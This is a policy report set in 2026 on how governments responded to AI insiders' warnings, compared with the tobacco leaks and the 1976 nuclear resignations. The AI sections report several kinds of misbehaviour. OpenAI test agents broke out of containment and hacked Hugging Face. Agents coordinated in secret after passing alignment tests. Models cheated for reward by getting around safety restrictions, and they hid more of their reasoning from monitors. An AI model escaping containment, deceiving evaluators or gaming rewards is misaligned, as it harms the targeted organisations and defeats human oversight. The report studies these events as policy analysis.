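| Senate hearing, September 2024 | 1 | Supplied the subject and a witness |
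| SB 1047, passed by the legislature and vetoed, 2024 | 1 | Insiders supported a bill already under way |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025 | 1 | Strong, but not law by August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | 3 | Partial |

Grassley's federal bill is the change most clearly traceable to the warnings. He introduced it nine months after writing to Altman, and it would protect staff who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken, which is the gap the open letter's signatories had described. He had long campaigned against restrictive agreements and would probably have been receptive anyway, but OpenAI's contracts gave him a case in this industry. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that press coverage did for Kokotajlo what the law could not.

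After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which cites the right-to-warn letter. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53 and its whistleblower protections. He had already put such protections in SB 1047, so he would probably have tried again without the letter. The insiders' most likely contribution was to give legislators a concrete example of a company silencing its staff.

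## What did the warnings of 2026 lead governments to do?

In 2024 insiders had warned mostly about future dangers. By the summer of 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, so insiders who spoke out that year were adding to existing news coverage. Governments responded faster than they had in 2024, and two formal investigations (level 2) became public in September. But by early December Congress had passed none of the frontier safety bills before it, and the dates suggest that neither investigation began because an insider spoke publicly.

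### Warnings inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Months before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, two employees gave executives a more specific warning, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter that House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October, citing The New York Times.

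The tests also produced signs of trouble. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May an internal team at OpenAI had noticed that the company's models had reached the internet from a test environment meant to keep them off it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

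Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability and copied private source code. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in commercial products to see how far the agents could go. METR later found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

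The two employees had warned about something they could see at work, and an inspector could have checked their claim. OpenAI gave the claim some support in October, when it said it had replayed the breach through its new monitoring tools, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so the result probably overstates how well the tools work, but it suggests that better monitoring was feasible.

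The warning drew no government response (level 0), because no official is known to have heard it before the attack. The executives who heard it had the power to act, but they also had a release schedule to keep. After the attack, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for an account of what had happened, and the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings. Casar and his colleagues complained about the omission two months later.

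### The July attack and the Pacing the Frontier letter

The Hugging Face attack was a focusing event for AI, meaning a sudden, visible harm that puts a known problem at the top of the political agenda. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers these disclosures and the political response.

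On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models, so he must have drafted it earlier. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and an explanation of why it had not noticed the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later 28 members of Congress joined Rep. Greg Casar in a letter complaining that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*,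 2026). The same day, his office published a letter urging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to hold open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both sent Casar some information, but on 2 September he judged both replies inadequate (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

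These were requests for documentary evidence, and the companies could decide how much to hand over. Casar was in the minority party and could not issue a subpoena.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees, including executives, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Only thirteen people had signed the right-to-warn letter of 2024. The 2026 signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. They urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

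The letter had little visible effect on officials. The two bills were already before Congress, and the letters of early August were about the attack. The signatories had asked for the means to slow down later, which gives an official less to act on than a report that a particular company's agents have escaped. Executives are also unlikely to sign a letter that accuses their own companies of anything.

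### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. He had moved to Anthropic only that July, the month of the attack.

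He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt" (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026), anticipating an objection that critics had also raised in 2024.

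Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He stressed that current models posed relatively little risk and that he was concerned about future systems able to improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing models that may outperform their human supervisors, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad within a few years. He added that more senior staff tend to be more concerned.

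If Marks is right about seniority, officials have more reason to take the warnings seriously, because senior staff see more of a company's work. But he was giving his own impression of his colleagues, and all three men expressed concern without publishing test results or internal memos with their statements.

Lawmakers reacted the next day. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the posts "highly concerning" and said they reminded him of a podcast interview the year before in which Elon Musk had put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10–20%. Lieu described the posts as "exhibit number 739" in the case for his kill switch bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that researchers were resigning, that models were "breaking out of their labs", and that Congress should do its job. Sanders announced his pause bill the same day.

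Each politician's reaction fitted a position they already held or a bill already under way. Cruz had already heard a similar estimate from a more famous source, and Lieu joked about the resignation as one more item on a long list. Coxon gave them a large audience and a reason to speak that day.

The attention did not produce agreement in Congress. On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that bipartisan talks were continuing in the Senate Commerce Committee and that OpenAI was the most supportive company. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that, by the next day, several new bipartisan efforts had begun since the insiders went public, and existing proposals had been revived. But Speaker Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after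 the November election.

### Two investigations and a voluntary accord

In the same week that Coxon resigned, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, International Business Times reported on 10 September in *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026).

On 15 September Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, introduced in 2025, to create a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems. They argued in their letter that recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Solender linked their request for a vote, which is level 1, to the insiders' warnings, but the senators' stated argument was about the attacks.

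The second investigation is by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If that is correct, neither Coxon nor OpenAI's admission can have started it. A confidential complaint might have, but the agency does not normally say what prompts its investigations.

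The White House accord of 29 September is harder to classify. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax two weeks earlier. It provides for audits, but nobody can enforce it in court, so it counts as a statement (level 1).

The administration had been moving towards a voluntary arrangement before any of that summer's public warnings. It was discussing voluntary standards with the companies by 1 July, and by 17 July it was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to reports that Lau and colleagues collected. The insiders were probably not the reason for the accord, but they may have influenced its details, because Amodei and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators after Coxon resigned and the accord then included outside audits.

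### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract, and Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses. It was the council's first hearing before all 51 members since 2022, and Speaker Julie Menin had called it to consider a package of AI bills, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026).

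Coxon told the members that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not say how large the risk was.

The witnesses' accounts of their own work were more useful as evidence. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". An investigator could test that claim by comparing how much code staff merge with how long they spend reviewing it. Turner said he sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. According to Turner, Hassabis passed the proposals to two senior policy staff, and Google signed the contract before the two had finished evaluating them. Google's records could confirm or refute this account,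 although it concerns military use rather than the training of dangerous models.

Kokotajlo spoke mainly as an outside expert. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier and had to rely on others' reports of the attack. He argued that the company's agents had scored reasonably well on alignment tests before they "formed a swarm and coordinated in secret".

The Korea Times reported that Coxon also called for "some kind of slowdown on the frontier" so that computer scientists could improve their methods of keeping models in check. The council cannot order a slowdown, and its hearing was a level 1 response.

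### The Axios report of 24 November

In September Coxon had spoken about the pace of AI development and the danger of future systems. Seven weeks after the New York hearing, Mills reported on models that already existed. Her sources said that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

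They traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning. As models improve, they get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. They also now write out less of their reasoning, which leaves human monitors with less to check. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

These claims rest more on observation than a forecast of extinction does, and test records could confirm or refute many of them. But the article did not include those records, so a senator who read it would have known what to ask for but would have had no records to show colleagues.

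*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that four senators had responded by the next day. Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said that people inside AI companies were sounding the alarm and called for independent examiners to work inside the companies. Brian Schatz, also a Democrat, said waiting until the following year was "absolutely indefensible." Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress had to step up, and Sanders repeated his demand for a pause. These responses are all level 1. Kelly and Schatz were unusually direct in crediting the insiders, but none of the four was a Republican, and Democrats would not control the Senate until January.

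### The companies' own pauses

Companies interrupted the training of frontier models in 2026, but no government ordered them to. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some tests while they added monitoring. In late September OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

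On 29 October, in the letter that described the two employees' earlier warnings, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, after the company dismissed three researchers who say it punished them for speaking out, an account OpenAI disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The members could not maintain the pause themselves.

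Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced in an essay that the company would delay pre-training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also asked Congress to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

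A chief executive is an insider too, and nobody can dismiss these warnings as the grievances of former staff. But Amodei could delay Anthropic's training without government permission. He argued that companies in a close race need a law that also binds their rivals, and officials can assess that request without deciding how dangerous any one model is.

### Which responses did the insiders trigger?

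The table lists the main official responses in date order. Two of the September entries came only days after Coxon's resignation but concern the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Level | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 23 July | Bills from Warner, and from Lieu and Moran | 1 | Warner's was under way before OpenAI's admission; the attack probably helped both |
| 3 and 10 August | Letters to OpenAI and to the House Speaker | 1 | The incidents |
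| 9 September | Statements by Cruz, Sanders, Lieu and Trahan | 1 | Coxon |
| By 10 September | Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | 2 | The Hugging Face attack |
| 15 September | Push for a vote on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 1 | The incidents, with new attention from the insiders |
| 29 September | White House accord | 1 | Talks under way since the summer |
| Confirmed 30 September | FTC investigation | 2 | Unknown, but reportedly older than OpenAI's disclosure |
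| 5 October | New York City Council hearing | 1 | Coxon and other insiders |
| 29 October | House Democrats' letter to OpenAI | 1 | The firings, the earlier internal warnings and the incidents |
| November | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | 1 | Unclear |
| 25 November | Senators' calls for new restrictions | 1 | The Axios report |

In the seven weeks between OpenAI's admission and Coxon's resignation, members of Congress introduced two bills, wrote to the companies and asked for hearings. That is a rough guide to what Congress would have done had he not resigned. After he resigned, more members spoke and more of them worked across party lines, but most were still doing the same kinds of things.

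Hawley's investigation is the possible exception, because it became public within two days of the resignation. Coxon may have affected the timing, but OpenAI had published its report on the attack two weeks earlier, and watchdog groups had been asking Congress to investigate since 31 July. The attack is the more likely trigger, because it gave Hawley something to investigate and he would have had the same reasons to open a case without Coxon.

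The attack also contributed to Coxon's resignation, since METR's report on it had shaken him. A senator who seems to be responding to an insider may therefore be responding to the same event that prompted the insider to act. The incidents also made the insiders easier to believe, since a warning about losing control of AI sounds less speculative when agents have just escaped. The two effects are hard to separate, and Trahan cited the resignations and the escapes in the same sentence.

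The New York hearing is the government action most clearly prompted by insiders. Menin may well have proposed AI bills anyway, but three former employees were central to the hearing, and the council departed from its usual practice to compel two of them to appear. Without Coxon's resignation, the full council probably would not have met on AI that October. The senators' November statements also pass the trigger test, because they responded to news that came from Axios's sources.

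The House caucus is a weaker case. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than two dozen members from both parties had joined. They plan to help write AI bills and to investigate why AI systems malfunction or are compromised. The plan to investigate suggests that they had the year's incidents in mind. A caucus is informal and cannot compel testimony.

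The strongest federal measure of 2026 came before the Pacing the Frontier letter and Coxon's resignation, so neither can have prompted it. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a restriction of particular products (level 5), and the administration lifted them around the start of July after talks with the company. The controls show that an administration opposed to heavy regulation was willing to restrict a frontier model when it saw its own reason to.

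European governments did not respond to the same warnings with new rules for frontier training. The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator (level 1), but such committees usually take months to produce a report, so Coxon is unlikely to have influenced this one. The EU's most recent change to its rules, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed duties on high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review.

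### What had become law by December

No federal bill on frontier safety had become law by early December. Several drafts, some bipartisan, were circulating in Congress, but members had no clear consensus on which ideas to include, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. They also had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. Sanders told the Senate that week that AI development should be considered a national emergency.

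The measure closest to passage was a small Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers. The House included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed in July by 216 votes to 212. If the programme survives the negotiations over the final bill, it will be a level 3 response. But it would cover the Defense Department rather than the companies that train frontier models, and the House voted for it before Coxon resigned.

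Democrats will control both chambers and be able to issue subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They have indicated that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which could finally produce the logs that Casar requested in August. Investigators could also request the employee warnings that he complained were missing. Hawley's investigation may need a Democratic sponsor to continue, since his party is losing control of the Senate.

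AI safety will have to compete for investigators' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that members have promised, and Nvidia dominates its late November entries. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair with a woman US officials suspect is a Chinese intelligence asset, and members want to know whether restricted chips reached China. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Unless they settle that dispute, an employee who wants to testify about an unreleased model may have several committees to choose from, none clearly responsible for frontier training.

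## How did tobacco company documents lead to regulation, and why did it take so long?

Two insiders at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had internal records, or first-hand knowledge that such records could confirm. Most AI employees who spoke out in 2024 and 2026 had neither. In 1994 a paralegal's copies of the company's files reached Congress and the press, and lawsuits later forced the industry to publish tens of millions more pages. Even so, Congress did not let a federal agency regulate cigarettes until 2009, which was 15 years after the leak and 46 years after the best-known leaked memo.

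### What the companies knew and what they said

Brown & Williamson was the US subsidiary of British American Tobacco. In July 1963 its general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo on how to respond to a forthcoming report on smoking by the US Surgeon General. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces extracts. "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," Yeaman wrote, so the company was "in the business of selling nicotine". He was more guarded about cancer, listing it among the charges he expected in the report, but he thought research was very unlikely to clear cigarettes. He suggested a mild warning on packs, partly because it would help companies argue in court that smokers had known the risk.

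According to University of Pittsburgh teaching material, the Surgeon General's advisers asked the industry for any relevant information, but the companies did not share what they knew about nicotine. The advisers' report of January 1964 linked smoking to lung cancer but called it a habit, not an addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) reports that one adviser, a pharmacologist with undisclosed ties to the industry, had persuaded the others to use definitions that led to this conclusion. The Surgeon General did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988.

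Company scientists described cigarettes as a way of taking a drug. In 1972 one at Philip Morris urged executives to think of the pack as "a storage container for a day's supply of nicotine". A Supreme Court justice later quoted the passage in an opinion reprinted in LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*. Views inside the industry varied, and Elias and colleagues found Philip Morris documents from the mid-1990s containing the argument that nicotine was only one of several reasons people smoke. Many addiction researchers now accept a version of that view, but it was far from the companies' flat public denials.

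In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked them whether nicotine was addictive. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds answered that cigarettes did not meet the classic definitions of addiction because they caused no intoxication. Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive", according to extracts in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*. The Justice Department investigated the testimony but never charged the executives with perjury, which would have required proving what each man believed.

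### How the records came out

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied the company's files while sorting them for use in lawsuits. Frontline reports that Richard Scruggs, a trial lawyer, and Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, leaked the papers to Congress. On 12 May 1994, about four weeks after the executives testified, 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-smoking campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The only return address was "Mr. Butts", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Cigarette Papers*.

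Glantz gave the papers to his university's library, and Brown & Williamson sued to remove them. According to the UCSF Library, the company lost and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal. The collection grew to about 10,000 pages, partly because the company released documents of its own to counter press stories, according to *Stubbing out the truth* in Times Higher Education. In July 1995 the medical journal JAMA published several analyses of the papers. One of them, *Nicotine and addiction*, covers 22 years of research and comment on nicotine by employees of Brown & Williamson and its parent company.

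Williams would have been easy to discredit as a witness, because Brown & Williamson accused him of theft and he had sought money from the company for his heart disease. But nobody had to rely on his word, because the company all but confirmed the papers were genuine when it sued to recover them.

Jeffrey Wigand's evidence depended more on his own credibility. He had been Brown & Williamson's vice-president for research until the company fired him in 1993, and a confidentiality agreement restricted what he could say. He secretly helped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. In November 1995 he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry that Sandefur and other officers had described the company as being in the nicotine delivery business. CBS held back an interview with him for fear of a lawsuit and broadcast it in February 1996. Brown & Williamson sued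 Wigand and compiled a long dossier attacking his character. Williams's papers supported much of what Wigand said about nicotine, which limited the damage.

Litigation produced far more evidence than either man could have taken. Starting in 1994, states sued the companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and the courts made the companies hand over internal records. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required them to put millions of documents in two public depositories. The industry later supplied 40 million pages for an online archive at the UCSF Library, about 10,000 times as many as were in the box that reached Glantz.

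### The FDA's rule of 1996

Almost 31 years passed between Yeaman's memo and the arrival of the box, but the FDA issued a rule only two years and three months later. The law let the FDA regulate products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Cigarette makers had long ago stopped advertising such effects, and for decades the FDA had said it had no jurisdiction unless the makers made health claims.

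The FDA was already reconsidering whether to regulate cigarettes before the leak. Its commissioner, David Kessler, announced in February 1994 that he might do so, but he told Congress that spring that the agency did not have sufficient evidence of intent. Elias and colleagues credit internal documents and whistleblowers with motivating the FDA's attempt, though the dates suggest that the documents and whistleblowers strengthened a case Kessler had already begun to build. The FDA also argued, without needing secret papers, that manufacturers must have foreseen nicotine's effects because everyone knew about them, and that most smokers smoked to get those effects.

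The FDA proposed its rule in August 1995 and received more than 700,000 comments, the most in its history. The final rule of 28 August 1996 was meant to stop children from starting to smoke. It banned sales to anyone under 18, restricted vending machines, limited most print advertising to black-and-white text, and kept billboards at least 1,000 feet from schools and playgrounds.

Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued. A district court upheld the FDA's authority in 1997 but threw out the advertising limits and suspended most of the rest, leaving the ban on sales to minors in force. An appeals court ruled against the FDA entirely in 1998.

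### Why the Supreme Court rejected it

On 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion, which Sandra Day O'Connor Institute's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* reprints in part, accepted that smoking was a grave public health problem. She held that the agency lacked the power to act, for reasons that ran as follows:

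1. Any drug or device the FDA regulates must be safe for its intended use.
2. The FDA had itself found that cigarettes were dangerous and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if they fell under the law, the agency would have to ban them.
3. Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.
4. Congress therefore could not have meant to put cigarettes under the FDA.

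She also pointed out that Congress had considered and rejected bills to give the FDA this power, and had overridden other agencies that tried to regulate cigarettes. In 1965 Congress replaced a strict warning rule from the Federal Trade Commission with a milder one. In 1976, after a court held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes, Congress took that power away.

The company documents did not affect this reasoning, because O'Connor assumed for the sake of argument that the FDA could prove intent without advertising claims and still ruled against the agency.

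Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the documents were central to the FDA's change of position. He argued that the agency had denied its own authority for decades mainly because it could not prove intent, and that it obtained the proof in the early 1990s. He also attributed the change to a firmer scientific consensus and a new administration. He thought the law let the FDA choose a milder remedy than a ban, since a ban could do more harm by driving addicted smokers to a black market. O'Connor replied that the FDA's earlier denials had been essentially unconditional. Much depended on how the justices read a 1938 statute that Congress had passed without discussing tobacco.

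### Nine more years in Congress

The 2009 Act came 15 years after the leak. The FDA took two years and three months to write its rule, litigation took another three years and seven months, and Congress then took more than nine years to grant the authority that the Court had found the FDA lacked.

Congress had come close earlier. In June 1998 a Senate bill that would have given the FDA authority over tobacco failed after the companies spent roughly $40 million on advertising against it. In 2004 the Senate approved similar powers, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped them. The House passed a bill in 2008 over the Bush administration's objections, but the Senate did not vote on it. The industry also had allies in tobacco-growing states, and the major companies could afford to fight for years in courts and committees.

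Philip Morris eventually decided it could accept regulation. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, describe the final law as a compromise between the company and health groups that grew out of a failed 1997 settlement. They argue that even a well-designed law would have suited Philip Morris, because the company led the market and regulation tends to preserve the status quo. Glantz had received the leaked papers and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against the industry, so they are not neutral, but the company's own planning documents support their argument.

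President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009, after the Senate passed it 79–17 and the House 307–97, according to *Call to Action*. The Act revived the FDA's 1996 marketing rules, banned most flavoured cigarettes and let the agency order reductions in nicotine and other harmful ingredients. But it forbids the agency to ban all cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero, and it exempted menthol from the flavour ban. The terms were negotiated when Republicans looked likely to stay in power, and Glantz and colleagues complain that health groups did not renegotiate them after the 2008 election.

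Lawsuits continued after the Act passed. An appeals court struck down the FDA's picture warnings for cigarette packs in 2012. The agency issued new ones in 2020, and manufacturers were still delaying them in late 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. In November 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge, more than 15 years after Congress called for graphic warnings.

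### What the documents added

Officials had known since 1964 that smoking killed, and since 1988 that nicotine was addictive. The records revealed that companies had accepted much of this privately while denying it in public.

Evidence of addiction mattered most in court. Yeaman noted in 1963 that, with one exception, companies had won the smokers' lawsuits that reached judgment by arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. A later memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because an addicted smoker could hardly be exercising free choice. The companies' defense was weaker still against state governments, which had paid for smokers' treatment but had not chosen to smoke.

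In November 1998, 46 states signed a settlement with the largest tobacco companies, after the other four had settled separately. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years, stop using cartoons and billboards in their advertising, and publish their documents. The leak to Glantz did not start the litigation, because Moore and Scruggs were already preparing Mississippi's case when he received his box of documents. But it probably helped the states get more from the companies, which risked a larger award from a jury that read the papers.

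The federal government's racketeering case relied even more heavily on the records. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler (no relation to the FDA's commissioner) ruled that the companies had misled the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. She barred them from denying that nicotine is addictive and extended their duty to publish documents. An appeals court upheld her findings in May 2009, describing "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity". Without internal records, government lawyers would have struggled to prove what the companies knew.

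The 2009 Act has a weaker connection to the insiders. Its official findings quote Judge Kessler on marketing to young people, but the votes also depended on a change of president, Philip Morris's support and decades of medical evidence.

| Date | Government response | Level | Contribution of insider evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 and 1970 | Warning labels, then a ban on broadcast advertising | 3, then 4 | None; both followed the Surgeon General's report |
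| April 1994 | House hearing with company chiefs | 1 | The leaked papers were not yet public |
| From 1994 | Justice Department investigation of the executives | 2 | Cast doubt on their testimony |
| August 1996 | FDA rule, mostly blocked and struck down in 2000 | 4 | Strengthened the proof of intent |
| November 1998 | Settlement with 46 states | 4 | Strengthened the states' cases |
| August 2006 | Federal racketeering judgment | 3 | Central to the proof of deceit |
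| June 2009 | Tobacco Control Act | 4, and 5 for flavoured cigarettes | Indirect |

The settlement is hard to classify because the companies agreed to it. It counts as level 4 because state governments obtained it by suing and courts can enforce its marketing limits, though it did not change what was in a cigarette. No federal response reached level 6, and the 2009 Act barred the FDA from going that far.

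### How far the comparison with AI holds

The tobacco case closely resembles frontier AI in some respects. Wigand's confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson restricted what he could say about the company, much as OpenAI's exit terms restricted its former employees before 2024. In both industries, the companies held test results that officials had no routine way to see. An agency that tried to control frontier training under an old statute could also expect a court to ask whether Congress had meant to give it that power.

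Epidemiologists could count deaths from smoking, 400,000 a year, without help from anyone inside the industry, so the documents only had to establish what the companies knew and intended. Nobody can yet count deaths from a loss of control over AI, so a leaked test record would have to help show that the danger exists, and it would remain open to dispute in a way that the smoking deaths were not.

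Deceit would also be harder to find, because Amodei and other AI executives say openly that their technology could be catastrophic. A plaintiff would have to look for a narrower discrepancy, such as the one between OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack and the larger account that emerged later. There are fewer potential plaintiffs too. The states suing tobacco companies could present hospital bills and use their lawsuits to demand documents, but few people or governments can yet show a comparable loss from a frontier model.

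Time also matters more with AI. Yeaman's memo was still relevant in 1994 because Brown & Williamson was selling much the same product, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months of testing it. Records of how managers handled warnings would stay useful for longer than the test results, but 15 years is almost four times as long as ChatGPT has existed.

Strong action is easier to take on AI than it was on tobacco. The FDA rejected a cigarette ban partly because millions of addicted smokers would have faced withdrawal or turned to a black market. A halt to frontier training would leave existing models in use and apply directly to only a handful of companies.

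## What happened when nuclear engineers resigned in protest in 1976?

Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can also order a plant to close. Unlike the tobacco insiders, nuclear insiders therefore had a regulator that already had the power to act. In early 1976 four engineers resigned and accused the industry and the NRC of tolerating unsafe plants. Their accusations led to a congressional hearing and several reviews, but the NRC closed no plants in response. Three years later it closed five plants after engineers reported an error in a computer program.

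### The resignations

Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer at the NRC, coordinated the licensing review of Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City. He handed in his resignation on 13 January 1976, a few minutes before Mike Wallace of CBS interviewed the agency's chairman, William Anders. Anders learned of it from Wallace during filming, the NRC (1976) said in a press release. Pollard called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen", according to TIME's *Weighing the Evidence*. Charles Luce, chairman of the utility Consolidated Edison, answered that Indian Point had run for twelve years without harming the public. Most of that record came from the oldest reactor on the site, which the NRC had by then barred from operating until the company improved its safety.

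On 2 February, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor left General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group on containment, the structure meant to hold in radiation after an accident. They told the press they would campaign full time for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power.

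TIME's *The San Jose Three* reported that nobody doubted the engineers' sincerity, but that they had offered no new arguments for their change of mind. Minor said a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the previous March had shaken him, so a public event had influenced him, as the Hugging Face attack would later influence Coxon. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. General Electric said the engineers had never raised any broad concern with management, but they said they had told their superiors about their doubts.

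### The defects and the answers to them

Pollard's allegations were specific. In his *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (Pollard, 1976), he described four main problems at Indian Point:

- Some pipes through the containment wall lacked the valve arrangements that NRC rules required, and operators would have to close certain valves by hand in an accident.
- Water collecting inside the containment after an accident could submerge valves and disable them.
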